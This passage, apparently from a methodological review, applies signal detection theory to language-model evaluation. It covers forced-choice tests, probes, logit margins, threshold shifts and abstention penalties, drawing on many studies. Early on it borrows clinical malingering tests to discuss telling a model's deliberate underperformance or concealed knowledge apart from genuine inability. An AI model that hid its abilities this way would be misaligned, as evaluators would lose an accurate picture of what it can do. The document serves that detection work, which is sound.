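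None of this affects the narrower conclusion an evaluator needs. Above-chance choices prove that the information reached the response, whether or not the subject was aware of it. A subject that says it cannot tell may therefore still have the information.

### What below-chance choices show

Clinicians use forced choice to detect people who fake an impairment. A patient who claims not to remember a set of pictures sees each one beside a new picture and must pick the old one. A patient with real amnesia would score near 50%. A score far below that shows that the patient recognises the old pictures, just as the supposedly deaf construction worker's answers showed that he heard the tones. Pankratz, Fausti and Peed described the technique in 1975 for patients who claimed to be deaf.

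A person who guesses on 100 pairs will get 35 or fewer right about 0.2% of the time. The Test of Memory Malingering, which Tom Tombaugh published in 1996, has 50 pairs, and a guesser would get 17 or fewer right about 1.6% of the time.

A score near chance doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, because someone who fakes well will aim for about half right, which looks the same as guessing. Clinicians therefore also treat scores under 45 out of 50 on the Tombaugh test as suspicious, because most patients with real memory problems do better than that. A score of 40 suggests poor effort, but it doesn't prove hidden knowledge as a score of 12 does.

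Below-chance scores can also have causes other than deliberate underperformance. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Given a choice between the correct and the intuitive answer, the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive one, though they were not concealing anything. An evaluator should read a low score as concealment only if an ignorant subject would have no reason to prefer the wrong options.

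### The dispute over grammaticality

A dispute about whether language models know English grammar shows how much the conclusion can depend on whether the test is yes–no or forced-choice. The dispute began with OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023, which are now outdated, but the disagreement about method still applies.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models whether each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in all. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. None scored above chance on the ungrammatical sentences, whereas 80 human participants did well on both kinds. The models also often changed their answers when asked again. Dentella and colleagues concluded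 that the models were biased toward "yes" and insensitive to grammatical errors.

Those are separate claims, and signal detection theory can separate them. Because half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and from them d' and c:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | d' | c for answering "yes" |
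|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The least accurate model, text-davinci-003, had the highest sensitivity. It accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones, so its poor score on ungrammatical sentences came mostly from its low criterion for answering "yes". "Insensitive" is therefore too strong a description. But all three models had low sensitivity. They would have scored only 62% to 68% on a forced choice using the same evidence, so the "yes" bias hid very little ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

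In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) then retested the sentences. They wrote a partner for each one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue (a minimal pair). They calculated the probability that each of the two davinci models assigned to each sentence, without asking the models anything, and counted a model as right if the grammatical sentence was more probable. The models were at or near 100% on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, and on which the human participants had scored only 47.1%.

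That result is far above 68%, so the new test did more than remove a bias. A second experiment supports this. Hu and colleagues repeated the original questions with the instructions given to the human participants, which were to respond "C" for correct or "N" for not correct. The bias toward "yes" disappeared in text-davinci-003, but its accuracy stayed near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the humans. Some of the human answers may have been wrongly counted as errors, since 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had marked as ungrammatical.

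Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that grammaticality is not comparative. A sentence either breaks a rule or does not, and people can judge it without comparing it to another. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found in the new data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost exactly the accuracy of the original answers. They also criticized the retest's scoring, which had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a "C".

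The paired test requires only that one member of each pair breaks a rule, so the objection that grammaticality has no degrees does not count against it. Similarly, experimenters ask listeners which interval contained a tone, even though a tone is either present or absent. The missing cut-off is a more serious problem, because it suggests that the same probabilities contain information about grammaticality in one analysis but lack it in the other.

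In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain how this can happen. A sentence's probability depends on its grammar and also on how likely anyone is to express its message. The ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are far more common than those about Cordelia. Each added word also lowers the probability. When an analyst pools unrelated sentences, differences in message and length outweigh the effect of grammar. In a minimal pair, the two sentences have nearly the same message and length, so those effects cancel out.

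The formula for forced choice can include this. If the evidence for the two members of a pair has a correlation of ρ, then

P = Φ(d' / √(2(1 − ρ)))

If the best cut-off classifies 60% of sentences correctly, d' is about 0.5. The model would then choose correctly in 64% of pairs if the probabilities of the two sentences were independent, and in 95% if they had a correlation of 0.95. The same probabilities can therefore give poor accuracy with a cut-off and near-perfect accuracy in pairs.

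The 2025 analysis tested the explanation on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair rose and fell together. When the researchers pooled the English sentences, the area under the curve (AUC) never exceeded 0.75, even after they adjusted the probabilities for length or word frequency. The same models were right about 80% of the time when comparing the sentences within a pair.

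This answers the argument that a model without a cut-off must lack grammatical knowledge. It doesn't show that the early models could judge single sentences as people do, and the original study suggests they could not. An evaluator should not convert a score on minimal pairs into the d' for judging items one at a time, because the pairing removes noise that the model would face in ordinary use.

### Task demands

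The retest made two changes at once, pairing the sentences and replacing questions with probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already examined these changes separately with six older models. They asked the models whether a single sentence was good English, asked which of two sentences was better, and compared the sentences' probabilities directly. Every model that performed above chance did better when it saw both sentences than when it judged one at a time. Comparing probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as either kind of question.

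To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model needs to know grammar, but it must also understand the word "grammatical" and express its judgment in the requested form. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. A young child who has the ability being tested may still fail because the question is confusing. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of overlooking such obstacles when a language model fails.

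Hu and Levy suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as performance. They also report the linguist Roni Katzir's opposing view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Katzir argues that a person who makes a slip can correct it with more time, but a model cannot. This argument is weaker now that models routinely reason at length before answering, because the extra time helps them.

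Hu and Frank tested whether task demands affect weak models more than strong ones, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On number puzzles, for example, they either had the model write the answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the listed options. Models usually did better when the options were given, and the advantage shrank as models grew. On grammar and next-word prediction, models likewise usually did better when the researchers measured probabilities directly than when they prompted for a judgment, and this advantage also shrank with size. The effect of size on the advantage was statistically significant in three of the four tasks, though one family, Pythia, showed little change. They also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, and the less demanding tests revealed abilities earlier. A demanding test may therefore rank small models partly by how well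 they cope with its format.

In newer models, direct measurement does not always give higher scores than prompting. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used minimal pairs in 101 languages to test six families of models. Both main tests were forced choices, so neither allowed a bias toward "yes". One compared the probabilities of the two sentences, and the other showed the model both sentences and asked it to answer "1" or "2". The largest post-trained model in each family averaged 78% on direct probability and 70% when prompted.

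The average hides large differences between families. Llama 3 scored 79% directly and 57% when prompted, while Gemma 4 scored 76% directly and 82% when prompted. Gemma 4's base version had scored 86% directly, so post-training seems to have disturbed the probabilities it assigns to sentences much more than its ability to answer questions about them. An evaluator who relied on probabilities alone would have underestimated the post-trained model. It is safer to run both tests and treat the better score as the closer estimate of competence.

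The gap also depends on the language. For languages with little text on the web, post-trained models averaged about 63% even on direct probability, so they had little knowledge that prompting could fail to reveal. A short introduction in the language being tested, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", raised direct scores most in these languages. All the pairs test agreement, such as "the system acts" against "the system act", so the results may not hold for other parts of grammar. They also may not hold for models that reason before answering, because the researchers turned reasoning off.

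### Position bias, guessing and weak options

Forced choice removes the bias toward "yes" or "no", but a model may still choose the first option or the label "A" too often. Suppose a model with d' = 2 is so biased toward the first file that it is right on 99.8% of trials when the flawed file comes first and on 50% when it comes second. Its average accuracy is 75%, compared with 92% without the bias, and the ordinary conversion gives a d' of only 0.95.

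Evaluators often balance the positions, as Chen and Jumelet did. This prevents a preference for one position from raising the score, but the preference can still lower it, and some of Llama 3's difficulty with prompts may have this cause. The remedy is to treat "first" as the response and calculate its rates separately:

d' = [z(H₁) − z(F₁)] / √2

H₁ is how often the model answers "first" when the first option is correct, and F₁ is how often it does so when the second is correct. In the example, these are 99.8% and 50%, and the formula recovers a d' of about 2.

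Forcing a choice adds noise because the model has to guess on every question it knows nothing about. On 100 two-option questions, a model that guessed throughout would get 59 or more right about 4% of the time. Adding options reduces the role of luck, but only if the added options are plausible.

Weak options let a model reach the answer by elimination. If it can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others, it will score about 50% without knowing any answers. Easy elimination also spoiled the forced-choice check in Cacioli's March study. Researchers can measure the problem by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one and seeing how often the model picks it. A model that reliably chooses the replacement is probably matching options to the question, and may do the same when the right answer is there.

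### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

Even a fair forced choice may show an ability that the model can't use without options to choose from. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking six open-weight models to name the words described by 2,406 English and Chinese definitions. They gave each model 21 attempts per definition and counted a failure only if all were wrong. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

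The researchers then offered four options and showed them in four orders. A model counted as recognising a word if it chose correctly in at least three orders, which guessing would achieve about 5% of the time. Among the failures with a clear result, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

Elimination explains some of this recognition, but probably not all of it. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition, models chose the replacement in 28–41% of cases. When the right word was present, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement. With harder wrong options, the ratios fell to 5.7 to 1 and 3.2 to 1. When the researchers also required four of the models to define the word correctly, the ratios were 3.9 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. Under the strictest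 way of counting, unrecognised words outnumbered recognised ones in Chinese.

The strongest evidence came from a test without answer options. After a model had failed 21 times, the researchers gave it the word's first letter (or first character, for Chinese words) and 20 more tries. As a control, they also gave it 20 more tries without the hint.

| Hint | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
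|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" all 21 times when given the definition of "unilateralism". It picked "unilateralism" from the four options in every order. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 tries.

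The hint might help the model retrieve a word, or it might narrow a search through all the words that fit. Xia and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations. In English, a hint elicited the right word more often than a wrong word that fitted the definition equally well. This favours retrieval, but the comparison covers only 44 items. Under either explanation, the 21 failures did not show that the model lacked the word.

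The models' own reports did not show which words they could recognise. When the models could answer that a word was "on the tip of the tongue", they were about as likely to do so for words they could not recognise as for words they could.

The result may be specific to words. On 300 items of other kinds, a first-letter hint produced the answer in only 2% of failures. The four-option test nevertheless classed arithmetic problems as things the model knew but could not produce. A model can check four proposed answers to a sum without being able to work it out. Similarly, a model that picks the flawed file from a pair may be unable to find the same flaw in a large program.

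## Reading the evidence behind the answer

A forced choice stops a model from declining to answer, but it still yields only one pick per trial. If the model picks the same option every time, its answers contain no information about what it can tell apart. An evaluator with access to the model's token scores or internal states can examine earlier steps in the computation and often find where the right answer was lost.

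### From internal state to reply

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers at each token and revises that list in each of several dozen layers. The list is the model's internal state at that point. To choose the next token, the model combines the final state h with a fixed set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. If w_YES and w_NO are the weights for two answer words, the logit margin is

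m = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

In a forced choice, the model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero.

The evaluator can measure performance at four levels. Free text is the model's unrestricted reply, which may be wrong or contain no answer the scorer recognises. A forced choice allows only the answer words. The logit margin is the difference between the model's scores for those words, and it can vary between trials even when the answer stays the same. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. The evaluator trains it on examples with known answers and tests it on new ones. Some developers give outside users the token scores needed to calculate the margin, but a probe requires the model's weights or the developer's help.

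*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) points out that when a model gives a one-word answer, each step from internal state to margin to answer can lose information but cannot add any. This limit does not apply when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because each new token lets it compute further.

Margins need careful interpretation because a model can split its probability among several ways of writing the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines cases in which Qwen3.5-9B began with a wrong token even though the openings of the right answer together held at least 20% of the probability. On average, the most probable of those openings held only 26%. For this reason, Laubrock added up the probabilities of each answer's spellings, and excluded from the statistical comparisons any condition where the two answers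 together held less than 30%.

### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together help show why. In this table, "readout" means the part of the calculation that turns the model's internal state into scores for the answer words.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
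| Readout misses the information | Near 0.5 | High | Changing how the state leads to an answer, for example by training |
| Information absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | New knowledge or more computation |

A model can have more than one of these problems at once. "Absent" is also slightly too strong, because a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

### A model that answered "YES" 1,200 times

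Villuri and colleagues gave models a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%, so d' can't be calculated with the usual formula.

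The margin's AUC was 0.887, so a valid conclusion had a higher margin than an invalid one in about 89% of pairs. A probe reached 0.964 on logical structures that were not in its training data. But every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model answered "YES" to every conclusion, valid or invalid.

To correct this, the researchers chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated the process for each structure. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. This is close to the Φ(0.86), or 80.5%, that signal detection theory predicts for an unbiased observer with the margin's d' of 1.72. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

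Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, but the examples mostly recentred the margins, moving their average from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. They also reordered some trials, though the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that the examples taught the model any logic. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins achieved, so reasoning probably added evidence as well.

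A threshold fitted to one wording of the prompt gave accuracies between 63% and 83% on other wordings. The researchers also tested five models with 90 combinations of wording, answer words and option order. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was close to 50% however well the margin separated the trials. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so post-training did not create the problem in that model.

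The probe's score of 0.964 overstates how much logical reasoning the small model had done. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still reached about 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible on their own. Conclusions that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words provide better evidence. On those, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

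A maze task removed this shortcut completely. The model read a series of moves on a grid and a proposed final position. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of some other path, so a probe given only the position scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer and that the margin reflected only some of that. For paths of four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover, which shows that a probe does not always find hidden knowledge.

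### Replies that contain no answer

Larger models in the same family did not have the threshold problem, but one of them lost points in another way:

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scores lower than the 4B model when graded on free text, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO", and it was right in 93.7% of the others. Those 113 replies are format failures and should be counted separately from ignorance and caution. Reading the answer from the token scores instead recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy.

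Format failures can be much larger. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports model accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, when only the option labels changed. Average accuracy was 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals, both significantly lower than with ordinary numbers. The Phi-3 models scored close to zero with the less favourable labels. Random guessing among four options would average 25%, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain scores that low.

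Labels can also reverse the evidence. Villuri and colleagues told models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. When the options were listed in one order, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. The margin ranked almost every pair backwards, apparently because the model had matched the letters to the wrong verdicts. Accuracy was still about 50% after fitting a threshold.

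All of these tasks are synthetic and in English, and no model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters. It is therefore uncertain how often a misplaced threshold explains failures on ordinary material.

### When the evidence points the wrong way

Laubrock's tests used natural texts and found a problem that moving a threshold cannot fix. The six pairs of base and post-trained models judged the authorship of chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Probes could tell human texts from AI texts, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' margins did much worse, as these four of the 18 comparisons show:

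| Model | Texts | d' of base model | d' after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Textbook summaries | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chat messages | −0.36 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | Newspaper segments | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Chat messages | −0.07 | 0.28 |

Post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons and by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The average decrease remained fairly stable when Laubrock changed the prompt, but only eight comparisons showed a decrease with all three prompts.

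A misplaced threshold cannot produce a negative d' here. Moving the threshold is equivalent to adding the same constant k to every margin, and

P(m_AI + k > m_human + k) = P(m_AI > m_human)

so the order of the texts stays the same. A d' of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. In 76% of pairs, Qwen3 leaned more strongly toward "AI" for the human text than for the AI text. If the two sets of margins have the same spread, the false-alarm rate exceeds the hit rate at every threshold, and no threshold gets accuracy above 50% on a balanced test.

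Unlike the supposedly deaf worker, these models may have relied on the wrong cues. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult prose in the chats as signs of AI writing, but in this collection the AI messages were less formal than the students' own. The same mistake can arise without a language model. A classifier that Laubrock trained on word frequencies in news articles also tended to mislabel the chats, with a d' of −0.53, because the features that mark AI writing in news do not mark it in chats.

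A training experiment supports this explanation. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. Its d' rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, the three values were −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats nearly as well as before, so the training had mainly changed which features the answers depended on.

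Worked examples here improved discrimination as well as recentring the margins. Sixteen labelled texts in the prompt reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 tests on the chats, though two examples hardly helped. To see what examples have done, an evaluator should therefore compare both the average margin and its AUC with and without them.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the base models' answers had a d' of −0.88 for Apertus and 0.80 for OLMo 2. After post-training, d' rose to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could register, and to 3.10 for OLMo 2. The base models may have ignored the "not" and judged whether the city and the country belong together. A probe trained on statements without negation made this mistake when Laubrock applied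 it to the negated ones.

The difference may come from the training data. Laubrock searched the data used to turn OLMo 2 and Apertus into assistants, and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This post-training may therefore have taught the models to interpret the first kind of question correctly but left them to answer the second from whatever cues they had picked up. The search shows only a correlation, and post-training did not help every model. OLMo 3's base model already judged the negated statements perfectly, and its post-trained version did slightly worse.

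### Measuring both losses in speech models

Many failures probably combine a poor decision rule with a readout that misses information. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured the loss from each in five models. The models chose one of four letters to indicate whether the speaker in a recording sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral.

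Peng and Nuchged compared the accuracy of the replies with that of the best simple rule they could fit to the four option scores, which could shift, rescale and combine them. They then trained a probe on the whole internal state at the same token. The gain from the fitted rule measures what the model loses by simply taking the highest score, and the probe's further gain measures what the scores leave out. Three of the models gave these results on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech:

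| Model | Replies | Best rule on option scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Across the five models and two collections of recordings, probes were 27.8 percentage points more accurate than replies. The decision rule accounts for about 10 of those points and the readout for about 18. Format failures account for none, because almost every reply contained a valid letter. A better decision rule would recover most of the accuracy that Qwen2-Audio loses, but little of what Phi-4-MM loses.

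Part of the decision-rule loss was easy to repair. Peng and Nuchged estimated how strongly each model favoured each option on average, then adjusted the scores to cancel that preference. The adjustment assumed that the four emotions were about equally common, but it did not use the correct answers. Accuracy rose in all ten tests, by 1 to 14 points.

The readout loss is harder to interpret because the probe could use the whole internal state, while the fitted rule could use only the differences between four scores. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this extra information.

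### Whether the model can use what a probe reads

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the answer from the model's internal state. To conclude that the model knows the answer, an evaluator must also rule out that the probe learned the task itself or relied on a trivial pattern. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, where they assign random labels to words and test whether the probe can learn those too.

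Comparing probes with a simple text-only classifier is also useful. In Laubrock's study, word frequencies separated human from AI chats with a d' of 1.73, better than the typical probe. The probes may show only that the models retain information about which words a text contains. Villuri and colleagues found the same problem when models wrote their own conclusions. For the 4B model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, predicted correctness with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe.

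A model may not use information even when its internal state contains it. The direct test is to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They split the internal state into thousands of components and removed 16 at a time. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed 13% of the answers. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a probe could detect how deeply each bracket was nested in models of balanced brackets, but removing that information barely affected their behaviour.

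Peng and Nuchged ran a similar test on speech. They paired recordings of the same person saying the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the model's internal state from one recording to the other. Copying the part that directly sets the option scores changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than copying a random part. Copying other directions that a probe could read the emotion from added at most 2 points. The model might still use that information in a form too spread out for this test to detect, but the probe's accuracy alone is no evidence that it does.

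Interventions can also support a claim about the readout. The post-trained Apertus model had a d' of −0.04. Halfway through the network, Laubrock replaced some of its internal states with those of the base model. Replacing the states at the text being judged left d' near zero, but replacing those at the question that followed raised it to 0.41, almost the base model's value. By that point in the network, the loss was in how the model processed the question, not in how it represented the text.

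An evaluator can sometimes get a model to use this information in its answer. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) adjusted the model's internal state to move its choice toward the probe's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B improved only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. Because the probe was trained on labelled answers, the adjustment may add some of the skill it appears to uncover. The adjustment often failed to transfer to other benchmarks, and on most tests of factual knowledge the probes barely outperformed the models' own answers.

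With open-ended questions, the model also has to produce the correct answer before anything can select it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer where it was missing. They measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. The probe outperformed the best score based on token probabilities by 14% for Llama, 57% for Gemma and 40% on average. Using the probe to pick from the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to the models' ordinary replies. But for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

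## Shifting the threshold to see whether ability stays the same

Most evaluators cannot see a model's internal states, but they can still find out whether a threshold is hiding an ability by changing how answers are scored while keeping the questions the same. If the hit and false-alarm rates then rise or fall together along a single ROC curve, only the threshold has moved. If the rates move off that curve, the new scoring has affected what the model can tell apart.

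Psychologists run this check by changing the payoffs for hits and false alarms, by changing how often the signal occurs, or by asking observers to be strict or lenient. An evaluator can put any of these changes into a prompt. The model that finds 84% of flawed code files and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones has a d' of 2. If a warning about false alarms lowers those rates to 50% and 2%, d' is still about 2, but the threshold c for answering "flawed" has risen from 0 to 1. If the warning instead lowers the hit rate to 50% and leaves the false-alarm rate at 16%, d' falls to 1, which means the warning has made the model worse at the task.

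### How to run the check

1. Use the same questions in every condition, and include both signal and noise trials.
2. Write at least three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one that favours the response and one that discourages it.
3. Ask each question in a reversed wording too, such as "Is this file free of flaws?" beside "Is this file flawed?", and recode the answers so that both versions measure the same decision.
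4. Calculate the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d' and c for each version. If the model's token scores are available, calculate the AUC as well.
5. Decide in advance how large a change in d' would matter, and collect enough trials to rule it out.

Temperature and worked examples are poor tools for this check, because both can change the evidence as well as the threshold.

Finding no significant change in d' is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, since a small test could miss a real change. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model assesses building damage, counts a change as a pure criterion shift when d' moves by no more than 0.10 and c by more than 0.10. With 100 signal and 100 noise trials per condition, a d' of 2 and a c of 0, the difference in d' between two independent runs has a standard error of about 0.3, too large to verify a tolerance of 0.10. Getting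 a 95% interval of ±0.10 would take about 3,500 trials of each kind per condition, although using the same questions in both conditions usually lowers that number.

### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Servajean and Servajean ran enough trials, at least 10,000 per estimate. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the tasks described earlier: judging sentiment, telling speech from writing and spotting a deleted "the". The prompt either did not mention risk or said that one of the two answers carried a high risk.

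GPT-5 shifted its threshold in the direction a sensible observer would in all three tasks. Its c for giving the second answer was below −0.6 when the first answer was risky and above 0.6 when the second was. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common and d' is 2.3, a c of 0.6 is best when the risky error is about four times as bad as the other. The prompts gave no number for how much worse the risky error was, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 shifted too far or not far enough. The other two models mostly shifted in the right direction too, but two of their comparisons with the neutral prompt were not significant.

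Of 27 comparisons of sensitivity (d') between prompts, 19 showed no significant difference, four were too close to call, and four showed a clear change. The clear changes were 18% for GPT-5 on speech and writing, 41% and 37% for GPT-5 on the deleted word, and 13% for DeepSeek on speech and writing. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so the warning may have altered how it checked the sentences as well as how readily it gave each answer. Stating base rates can also shift a model's answers, but in Laubrock's experiment base models shifted less than the stated rates warranted and most post-trained models shifted more.

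Prompts that state a penalty for wrong answers and let the model decline have worked less well. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tells the model how many points it gets for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The settings range from 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 points and −1. If refusing scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being correct is above 89% in the first setting and above 11% in the last. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct, which is enough to justify answering in the last setting.

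Models often ignore penalties that are stated only in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" in this setting. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, even when the instructions told them to use their own uncertainty to decide whether to answer. Building the penalty into training worked better. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained with different penalties learned to take different amounts of risk.

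Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested why models fail to follow a stated abstention rule. The prompts told 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold. Raising the threshold should make a model abstain more. But when the prompt included a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Adding that line had a much larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75.

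Moon also showed the models a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so not knowing their own chances of being right cannot be the whole explanation for their failure to follow it. Larger models may do better. In an earlier case study that Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still did not outscore a policy of never answering.

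If an evaluator states a penalty and the model's behavior doesn't change, the threshold hasn't moved, so the evaluator has learned nothing about sensitivity. A plain warning about one answer may move the threshold when a numerical rule does not.

### Questions with a known amount of evidence

A criterion calculated from hits and false alarms depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so zero on one benchmark need not mean the same as zero on another. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT to give every model the same scale. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A rule then computes how much the tool would help:

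ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

Here v is how far the situation is from normal, δ is the direction in which the tool changes it (+1 or −1), and μ is how strongly. The right answer is "Yes" when ΔU is above zero. A blanket warms a person by one step, for example, and an ice bath cools them by two:

| Person's state | Blanket | Ice bath |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold (v = −1) | +1, Yes | −2, No |
| Very hot (v = +2) | −1, No | +2, Yes |

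All four questions require the same knowledge of blankets and ice baths, so the model has to use the person's state to get them right. Language models supplied the tools' properties, but the rule computed every answer. A text classifier given only the wording had an AUC of 0.498 on new situations and tools, which is about chance, so the wording alone does not predict the answers.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

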